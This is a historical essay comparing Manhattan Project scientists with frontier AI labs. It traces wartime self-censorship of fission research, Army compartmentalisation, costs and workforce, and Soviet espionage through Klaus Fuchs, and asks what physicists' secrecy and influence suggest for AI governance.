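# The Manhattan Project's Scientists as a Precedent for AI Labs

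## The comparison and the wartime project behind it

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme that, with British and Canadian participation, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It moved many of the world's leading physicists, including a good number of refugees from Nazi and Fascist rule, from universities to a few secret laboratories. US aircraft dropped one of its bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Historians know the project in unusual detail, which makes it a natural case for studying whether experts in a dangerous technology keep it secret, steer its use and shape how the world governs it when most of them work at a few institutions.

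Writers on artificial intelligence have put this question to frontier AI labs since the mid-2010s. A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and do mathematics rather than perform a single task. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Meta also trains large models, and Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which trail the leaders by some months. These developers are mostly commercial firms working in peacetime, unlike an army laboratory in a world war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts that difference among several and warns against using the history as a map, preferring to read it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

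The question combines three claims. The first, about secrecy, is that the people who hold the knowledge can keep it from rivals for long enough to matter. The second, about the use decision, is that the people who build a technology have a real say in whether, how and against whom it is used. The third, about governance, is that the builders' expertise earns them a lasting part in writing the rules afterwards. Physicists could have succeeded at any one of these and failed at the others.

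A fourth claim underlies them, that concentration makes each of the other things easier. A few laboratories are easier to guard than a whole profession, and colleagues on one campus can quickly agree on a position. But an employer can also supervise scientists more easily when they are in one place, so concentration might help secrecy without increasing the scientists' influence. Much depends on who ran the laboratories and what a bomb required besides physicists.

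### Why a bomb took factories and ore

At the end of 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons strike them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission releases energy and more neutrons, usually two. If, on average, more than one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows at each step. This is a chain reaction, which can be controlled to supply heat but can otherwise cause an explosion.

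Neutrons are easily lost, however. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter from the official account that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote for the Army, explains that a neutron can escape through the surface, be absorbed by an impurity, or be absorbed by the uranium without causing fission. Escape depends on surface area and fission on volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical size is the size at which gains and losses balance. In the summer of 1940, guesses of how much of the right material a bomb would need usually ranged from one to a hundred kilograms.

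Getting that material was the hard part. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, can sustain one, but it makes up only about one part in 140. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them repeatedly, in very large plants, using a weight difference of little more than one per cent. In December 1942, the project's leaders were planning a plant that would push uranium gas through 4,600 successive units.

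Plutonium offered a way round this. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium. That was easier than separating isotopes, but *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), says the laboratory process had to be scaled up about a billionfold. A plutonium bomb was also much harder to design. For uranium-235, a gun barrel that fired one piece into another was enough. Plutonium would have begun its chain reaction too early in such a device, so explosives had to crush it inward from all sides, a method called implosion. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, and it yielded fewer bombs.

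Both routes started with uranium ore, and the project began buying up the supply. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* traces most of its uranium to a mine in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* says the project's governing committee told its superiors in December 1942 that "We now have sufficient ores under control". By the end of the war, Ord writes, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Low-grade ore was too common for this monopoly to last.

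A government that wanted a bomb therefore needed tonnes of a particular metal and plants that took years to build, as well as the physics, much of which was already in print. These material requirements lent the secrecy claim some support even after the ideas were out, and they gave anyone who hoped to govern the technology something physical to count and inspect.

### The chain of command

Civilians still directed the work for the first half of 1942. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the federal agency for wartime research. James Conant, a chemist, was his closest associate on the bomb. Three physical scientists under them ran the main lines of research: Arthur Compton in Chicago, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Harold Urey at Columbia University.

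Bush's agency could pay for research but could not build an industry, so Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take on construction. In August 1942 the Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after the site of its first headquarters in New York. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer whose earlier projects included the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. By May 1943 the Army had also taken over the research contracts. According to Gosling, researchers dominated the effort until the middle of 1942, when it became a construction enterprise in which they "played a supporting role".

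The President and a small policy group stood above Groves. The group consisted of Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and Bush and Conant. A Military Policy Committee set day-to-day policy. Bush chaired it with Conant as his alternate, a general and an admiral served with them, and Groves was executive officer. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* says that the committee's creation in effect gave these five men control of every phase of the project. The committee's report of December 1942 describes its responsibility as covering both the manufacture of the bombs and "the plans for their use as a weapon".

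So a five-man group was responsible for planning the bomb's use almost three years before a bomb existed. Two of the men came from science, but both were administrators by then, and none of the five was a physicist working on the bomb. One soldier, Groves, was responsible for both secrecy and the preparations for use. Smyth's list of his duties includes maintaining security and "to arrange for use of the bombs when the time came", along with raw materials and production schedules.

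The physicists had more authority inside the laboratories. In January 1942 Compton decided to gather the scattered research on chain reactions at the University of Chicago, in what became the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab. Groups from Columbia and Princeton moved there that spring. Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and Nobel laureate, led the physics group. Leo Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, both Hungarian émigrés, worked there too. On 2 December 1942, in a racket court under a university grandstand, Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The reactor contained 400 tons of graphite and over 50 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and it ran at half a watt.

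The Met Lab became less important soon afterwards. Groves gave the plutonium plants to the chemical company DuPont, and Compton's scientists complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. Once the plants were under way, Gosling writes, the scientists served mainly as consultants. Chicago thus had a large group of first-rate physicists with less and less urgent work to do, which is relevant to the dissent of 1945.

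The urgent work had moved to Los Alamos, New Mexico, where Groves and the Berkeley theorist J. Robert Oppenheimer chose the site of a boys' school for a laboratory to design the bombs. Oppenheimer directed it from 1943. The staff lists in the American Institute of Physics's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* show how much of the profession the project had recruited. Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division, and Richard Feynman, Rudolf Peierls and Victor Weisskopf were among its group leaders. Frisch, who had named fission, led a group on critical assemblies. Fermi arrived from Chicago in 1944 to become an associate director.

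Production took place far from either laboratory. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Army took over 59,000 acres of farmland and built plants to separate uranium-235 by several methods at once, because nobody knew which would work. The K-25 gaseous diffusion plant was a U-shaped complex half a mile long. Another plant needed so much wire for its magnets that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to spare copper. DuPont built the full-scale plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, on nearly half a million acres beside the Columbia River. The construction camp there housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy.

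### Money, people and the few who saw the whole

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives spending to the end of 1945 in the dollars of the time:

| Item | Cost, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
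| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Gosling gives a higher figure, $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The monthly accounts reach that sum only at the end of 1946. By either figure, the bomb accounted for less than 1% of US spending on the war.

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) points out that about four-fifths of the money went on plants to make the explosive material. He argues that the bomb was therefore more a feat of industrial production than of research, and that popular accounts focused on Los Alamos misrepresent the balance between the two. On this view, the German programme failed chiefly because it never came near the industrial stage, regardless of what its physicists understood. Oppenheimer made much the same point to Congress in 1945, testifying that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that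 "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

Workforce figures show a similar pattern. Employment peaked at 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944, about one US resident in a thousand, according to a once-secret Army personnel history cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was high, around 20% a month among Hanford's construction workers, so the total number of people employed was far larger, about half a million by August 1945 by Wellerstein's estimate. Los Alamos is barely visible on the Army's graph of employment by site.

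The number of scientists among them is less certain because the project took no careful census. Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a historical organisation, with perhaps a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Their work made up about 8% of the total cost, but Ord argues that this figure understates how much the project depended on them. More money could have hired more builders, but it could not have produced more elite physicists within the span of a war, and physicists were also needed for radar and other military research. The United States had an unusual number of them, partly because of its many well-funded universities and partly because Hitler had driven so many Jewish scientists out of Europe.

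Ord and Wellerstein describe different kinds of importance, and both seem right. The physicists were close to irreplaceable, which gave them bargaining power, at least until the design was finished. But the government or its contractors owned everything else the bomb required, including the uranium, and would have kept it if the physicists had walked out. A walkout could still have slowed the work.

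Few of them knew about the whole project. The Army enforced compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker learns only what his or her own task requires, and many employees found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. No source gives a count of the people who knew everything, but the formal structure suggests there were very few: the five men of the Military Policy Committee, the President and the few officials above them, and in part the laboratory heads who met with Groves to coordinate the programmes. In 1945 the Army brought in William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, to prepare its public account, and let him travel between the sites and interview their leading scientists. According to The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*, he soon knew more about the project than all but "a handful"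 of the people working on it.

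## 1939 to 1942: physicists withhold their results and alert governments

By the summer of 1940, two years before Groves took charge and the Army imposed compartmentalisation, American physicists were already keeping fission results out of the journals, without orders from any official. Fermi had resisted the practice for more than a year. In remarks published in 1955, he recalled that "secrecy was not started by generals, was not started by security officers", but by physicists, and by Szilárd most of all (quoted in Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

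### A secret patent and a failed agreement

Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone knew about fission. His version needed an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He did not know which element might do this, but he applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty. Szilárd (1968), in *Reminiscences*, explained that British law kept a patent secret only if the government owned it, and that he knew from an H. G. Wells novel about a war with atomic bombs what publication might lead to. Wellerstein, however, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilárd mainly wanted to attract official interest and money.

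British physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the letter by telegram.

After the discovery of fission, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, according to Ord. Szilárd, by then in New York, wanted to keep further results from Germany. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, and Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilárd later remarked that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilárd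 took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) established from the participants' papers and interviews that only two groups in the world were doing the relevant experiment, one at Columbia and one under Joliot-Curie in Paris. Szilárd wrote to Paris on 2 February 1939 to say that he might soon cable a request for secrecy. Fermi also wrote two days later, but did not mention secrecy. By the middle of March both groups had detected neutrons from fission. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, then argued for holding the papers back, and Fermi gave way to the majority. Before Szilárd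 could cable Paris, he learned that Joliot-Curie's group had published.

The French note reported that fission released neutrons, but not how many. Szilárd's friends tried to keep the number unpublished. On 31 March Weisskopf telegraphed a proposal to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the date of receipt settled who had found what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a fission group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear theorist of the time, doubted that the plan would work but agreed to it.

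Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, but Weart found that he also had several practical reasons. The Paris group thought a bomb would take tons of natural uranium and was many years away. Power from reactors seemed close, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. As far as they could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they would have taken a request from Fermi or Bohr more seriously. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

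Finally, they believed that the secret was already out. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments emit some seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilárd explained this by cable, but Joliot-Curie replied the same day that he would publish.

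George Pegram, Columbia's head of physics, then decided that Columbia would stop withholding its results too. By Szilárd's account, a second misunderstanding contributed to the decision. Rabi concluded that the Columbia results had leaked when he discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew them, but Szilárd had told Goldhaber in confidence.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many readers that a chain reaction was a realistic prospect. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and Germany held a secret meeting on fission before the end of the month. Weart credits the paper with starting official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

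Conditions were very favorable for a pact to withhold results. Only two laboratories had the crucial measurement, many of the people involved knew one another, and most of them feared Hitler. But anyone who withheld results risked losing credit to someone who published, so one refusal was enough to undo the agreement. Szilárd disputed this at the time. He argued that if the others kept withholding their results, they could read the French results while the French could not read theirs, and Joliot-Curie would have to join them. Nobody else at Columbia was willing to try it. Voluntary secrecy seems to require a community small enough for everyone to agree, in which nobody has a strong reason to publish. Those conditions are hard to meet for AI labs that withhold research today.

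### Censorship by post

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States kept publishing. Szilárd asked officials to intervene, but the most he got was an admiral's suggestion in April 1940 that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilárd had already begun to keep individual papers out of print. In February he sent the *Physical Review* his calculations showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to publish them. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. This was a lot to ask of someone without a reputation, and Szilárd proposed a fund to compensate young physicists for papers they gave up. That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low,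 which made graphite a promising reactor material. When Szilárd suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilárd.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper predicting the steps that would produce plutonium, an element nobody had yet made. Turner had described what Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb, apparently without realising it. He also agreed to delay publication.

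This approach depended on Szilárd hearing about a paper in time. He did not hear about the work of Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who reported in the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 that they had made element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. That was the first step in Turner's sequence. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission research, but other physicists did, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

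By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a friend of Szilárd and Wigner, had found a better method. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he argued for censorship at a meeting of its research council. The council set up a committee on publications and made him chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. Without waiting for further authority, Breit wrote to the editors of the scientific journals and asked to see any paper touching on fission before they printed it. His committee sent each paper to a few experts for comment. It released the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

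Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. It soon controlled publication on plutonium as well. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered the element in December 1940 and wrote two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. According to Inference, the details in those letters were not published until after the war.

Breit succeeded where Szilárd had failed partly because German troops were by then pursuing the beaten French army. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit's plan was also better designed, because it needed the consent only of editors, while the 1939 plan had needed that of every laboratory. John Tate's office at the *Physical Review* handled nearly every important American physics paper. The plan's promise to preserve dates addressed physicists' fear of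 losing credit. But Breit had no authority over publication abroad and could not withdraw what was already in print.

### What the silence did to Germany and the Soviet Union

The strongest claim for self-censorship concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured how far neutrons diffuse through graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives his result as about 35 centimetres and the correct value as about 50. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that came from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly interrupted the supply. Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi had published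 his figure for graphite.

Recent work questions whether Bothe made a mistake that mattered. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues that he was right about the graphite Germany had, which was impractical for a reactor. On this account, the story of "Bothe's mistake" owes much to Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, who blamed Bothe more freely as the years passed. According to a research summary from the journal publisher EPJ, Fermi's own tests were just as discouraging in January 1941, and graphite became practical in the United States only because of a petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, found later that year, which contained exceptionally little boron. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that small traces of it can spoil a reactor.

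If this is right, the measurement Pegram withheld was less decisive than Weart supposed, though it could still have helped the Germans. A German physicist who read that American graphite absorbed far fewer neutrons than Bothe's would have had reason to suspect impurities. He would still have needed purer graphite and a government willing to pay for everything else a bomb required. Ord also points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate account of graphite's properties in 1940, and that the countries with most to gain from it appear not to have noticed. The British had also measured graphite wrongly and did not learn the truth until the Americans told them, so the secrecy kept an ally ignorant too.

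The element 93 paper did less damage than the protesters feared. The Soviets followed up on it only three years later, after spies had alerted them to plutonium. German physicists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, the month after the paper appeared, and may well have read it, but they never had a neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount of plutonium.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed during the war that new papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals, and correctly inferred a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The letter probably did not make a difference on its own, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's work on the Soviet bomb, but the story is popular because it suggests that censorship defeated itself.

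The doubt is reasonable because, although Flerov had guessed correctly, Moscow already had better evidence than a gap in the journals. Maslov had asked for military work on fission more than a year earlier, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), basing his case mostly on foreign physicists' published papers. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports about British and American work, which began to arrive shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archivist's note to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, attributes the small programme that Stalin started in the winter of 1942–43 to both scientists and spies.

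### Asking the state for help

The physicists who withheld their results from the public shared them with governments. Their first attempt, in March 1939, went badly. Fermi briefed a group of naval officials with his usual caution, and one of the Navy's advisers later telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

In July Szilárd concluded that a uranium-graphite reactor looked promising, and he and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians and agreed to write a warning to a Belgian minister. Szilárd then consulted Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, who told him that the letter should go to President Roosevelt instead. Szilárd drafted a long version and a short one. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939, and Sachs got it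 to the President in October.

Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilárd had planned to ask only for the government's endorsement, which he hoped would persuade private foundations to pay. When money came up, he mentioned $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The Army's representative objected that morale, not weapons, won wars. Wigner replied that in that case someone should re-examine the Army's budget, and the officer agreed to the $2,000.

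The money did not arrive until the spring of 1940, and Szilárd grew impatient. He tried to use his unpublished reactor paper to put pressure on the government. At his prompting, Einstein wrote to Sachs that the paper would be published unless somebody held it up. Sachs passed the letter to the White House, and the threat led to another committee meeting.

Meanwhile Frisch and Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, had asked how much separated uranium-235 a bomb would need. Most physicists who had considered a bomb had imagined one using tons of natural uranium. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Peierls found that a much smaller quantity of the pure isotope would explode, and that it was possible to separate enough. They sent their findings to the British government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing them in a journal. A government committee known as MAUD pursued the idea and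 reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Britain could not afford to build one, but the United States might be able to do so without much difficulty.

The report went to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence what it contained, and soon Bush was convinced as well. Bush removed fission research from Briggs's control, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941. Wellerstein told Grace that this was the turning point. He thought the bomb would have arrived at about the same time if Einstein had never signed a letter to Roosevelt.

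The physicists lost influence almost as soon as they gained official support. In June 1940, on Rabi's advice, they had secured places on a technical subcommittee that would coordinate the research. Briggs announced at its first meeting that he would dissolve it. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent money on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing. Fermi and Szilárd were not citizens. That November Szilárd went on the payroll of a $40,000 government contract at Columbia. Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235 there, but had orders not to discuss it with Szilárd or Fermi. Szilárd believed that, as a result, nobody in the American programme could tell the government that a bomb needed only a practicable amount of the isotope, and that the government had to learn this from the British. He wrote that the physicists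 had first suffered from a lack of official recognition and were now "suffering from having official recognition".

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay written with AI researchers in mind, argues that the scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, in response to a German program that Germany decided in 1942 not to expand. The essay overstates the role of the Einstein letter, which it treats as a call for a Manhattan Project but which led to $6,000 for graphite. Its criticism fits Oliphant's lobbying in 1941 better, but Oliphant could not have known what Germany would decide a year later, and only a state could pay for the factories. Once a state was paying, it also chose who sat on the committees and who could talk to whom. Szilárd, who in 1945 would petition against using the bomb on Japanese cities, had no authority to insist on anything.

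Grace's interview with Wellerstein was part of a longer study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute wanted to know whether Szilárd had really foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Grace's verdict as "at best limited or ambiguous success". MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists the reasons. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The campaign against publication probably slowed Germany on average across the ways events might have gone, but the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The Einstein letter led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

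Grace credits Szilárd's campaign with making physicists more aware of what their work could lead to, and with contributing to later systems of censorship. Wellerstein considers this Szilárd's most important contribution. He describes how responsibility for censorship passed gradually between 1939 and 1943 from individual scientists to journals, then to a civilian government agency, and finally to the Army. The people who set up the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary, and even the military planners thought that most of it would end soon after the war.

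## 1942 to 1949: secrecy inside the project, Soviet spies and the Soviet bomb

Compartmentalisation began before the Army took over. The civilian committee that took charge of uranium research in June 1940 adopted it to match Army and Navy practice. Rules of this kind kept Urey from discussing isotope separation with Szilárd. The civilians applied compartmentalisation mainly to research groups. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the Army extended it to virtually everything the project did.

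### How compartmentalisation worked

Supervisors divided employees into small teams, gave each team one phase of the work, and forbade the teams to inspect or discuss one another's work, so that each worker would know only what the job required.

Officers treated drawings and purchases in the same way. They broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no recipient could work out what a plant was for. They had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms. In correspondence, plutonium was "94" and Arthur Compton was "A. H. Comas". At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process they were running.

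Laboratories needed a written agreement to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew one up for the Met Lab and Los Alamos. The two laboratories could share information only if it would benefit the work at both. The agreement ruled out whole subjects, including production reactors and the project's timetable, and named the people at each site who could take part. Information on the most sensitive matters could be exchanged only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. For anything the agreement did not cover, project leaders had to apply to Groves or the district engineer.

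The rule also kept out elected politicians. Until 1944 the money came from the Army engineers' general budget, and Congress did not know what it was paying for. The project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed three House leaders in February 1944. In June, Stimson, Bush and a War Department budget officer briefed four senators. The legislators then got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) notes that Stalin is said to have known about the project long before Harry Truman did. Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945.

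### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer's letter of appointment, *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943), made him responsible both for reaching the project's goals "at the earliest possible dates" and for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, two duties that were hard to reconcile. Groves had wanted to put the scientists in uniform, but he postponed the idea after many of those Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer proposed instead that the scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory if they accepted tight controls on contact with anyone outside it.

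According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, from June 1943 a scientist at Los Alamos could read any document that would help him work more effectively or maintain security more easily, a looser test than strict need. Group leaders could give a colleague access to particular papers, and division leaders could give anyone with a clearance access to all of them. Nobody regulated conversation. Oppenheimer also started a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where scientists from different groups discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that the talks covered too much of the wider project. Oppenheimer answered that they were good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

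A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second fence surrounded the whole community. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail, and at first residents could leave the vicinity only in an emergency. Inside the fences, the scientists were less careful with documents, and night patrols collected about thirty unsecured ones a week.

Openness was useful because no single group could design the implosion bomb alone. Its designers had to fit together explosives, electrical circuits, metal parts and the theory of the chain reaction, and a change in one could spoil another. A physicist who knew only his own part might not notice that he had the answer to somebody else's problem. But anyone who understood how the parts fitted together could also betray the whole design, whereas under the strict rule a disloyal worker could usually give away only a component.

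It is hard to establish how much the strict rule slowed the project, because the project was never run without it for comparison. Szilárd told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if information about uranium-235 had circulated properly, but he was complaining about the civilian period, and the figure was his own guess. Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse company, left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at the Met Lab, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but called the lost time and wasted talent a "stiff price".

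Groves held the opposite view. The National Counterintelligence Center quotes him calling compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient because it stopped them from satisfying their curiosity. He may well have been right about the factories, where most of the work was repetitive, but his argument is less convincing for research. Groves accepted an exception at the laboratory with the hardest scientific problem, and his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for exchanging information with Chicago were too strict.

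### What counterintelligence caught

The project's agents posed as electricians, gamblers and hotel clerks, and one kept up the hotel job for more than two years. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports, from the project's declassified internal count, that the agents handled more than 1,500 leaks to unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Carelessness or ignorance caused most of the leaks. The agents found no German or Japanese espionage.

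FBI and Army investigators did catch Soviet sources at two laboratories. In February 1943 they learned that someone was passing information out of Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. They traced the leak to communists on the staff, whose party contacts were handing the information to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and put them where it could watch them. A Soviet agent with an engineering background had made contacts at the Met Lab by early 1944, and the FBI identified him that April. One of the employees the Met Lab then dismissed, a reserve officer, took highly classified papers to an Army posting in northern Canada, where security officers had them removed from his baggage.

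*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that Groves's staff caught no spies at Los Alamos, although they listened to telephone calls and read the mail there. The use of couriers may partly explain this. Security officers watched both weapons scientists and Soviet officials, so a meeting between the two was conspicuous. Harry Gold, an inconspicuous American with no job on the project, could meet each of them separately. The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found that sentence on a page the government had overlooked when it released the rest of the history.

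### Six leaks, and what might have stopped them

Money played little part in the espionage. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to "higher feelings", such as the good of the world, worked better on physicists, and offers of payment offended several sources. Checks for debts or unexplained income would therefore have found very little. Ord also stresses that the Soviet Union was an ally at the time. The United States was sending it industrial equipment and technical information, and granted its request for a kilogram of purified uranium, though officials made sure the sample was impure. Spies could tell themselves they were only adding to what the United States already sent.

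The first important leak came from London before the Manhattan Project existed. James Chadwick drafted the MAUD committee's report in July 1941, and the Soviets had a summary by September. American scientists received the report at about the same time, or perhaps slightly later.

John Cairncross is usually suspected of passing British atomic papers to the Soviets. A Cambridge communist had recruited him when he was a young official, and in 1940 he became private secretary to Maurice Hankey, a minister who sat on the committee supervising the British atomic work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites the historian John Earl Haynes as saying that the job gave Cairncross access to all the reports that came to Hankey's office. But Cairncross denied passing the atomic papers, and a letter in The New York Review of Books pointed to a footnote by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence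 service, that credits the diplomat Donald Maclean instead. Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951, and Cairncross confessed to spying in 1964.

Compartmentalisation would not have helped in either case, because a minister's secretary has to handle the minister's papers. An inquiry into the men's politics at Cambridge might have helped, but no American safeguard could have covered them.

Klaus Fuchs was a theoretical physicist who had risked his life as a communist student while the Nazis were rising to power. He fled to Britain, joined its bomb research in May 1941, and was soon passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1943 he went to New York with a British team and worked on gaseous diffusion. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he spent two years in Bethe's theoretical division and helped develop implosion. Carr, the senior historian at the laboratory's classified library, judges in *The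 Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020) that Fuchs knew as much about the bomb as anyone.

Fuchs had begun passing on what he had learned at Los Alamos by June 1945, and the Soviets had a very detailed description of the implosion bomb by October. He later told his interrogator that he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his secret work. His colleagues suspected nothing. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* recounts that US codebreakers eventually deciphered a wartime message from New York to Moscow that pointed to him. British police arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

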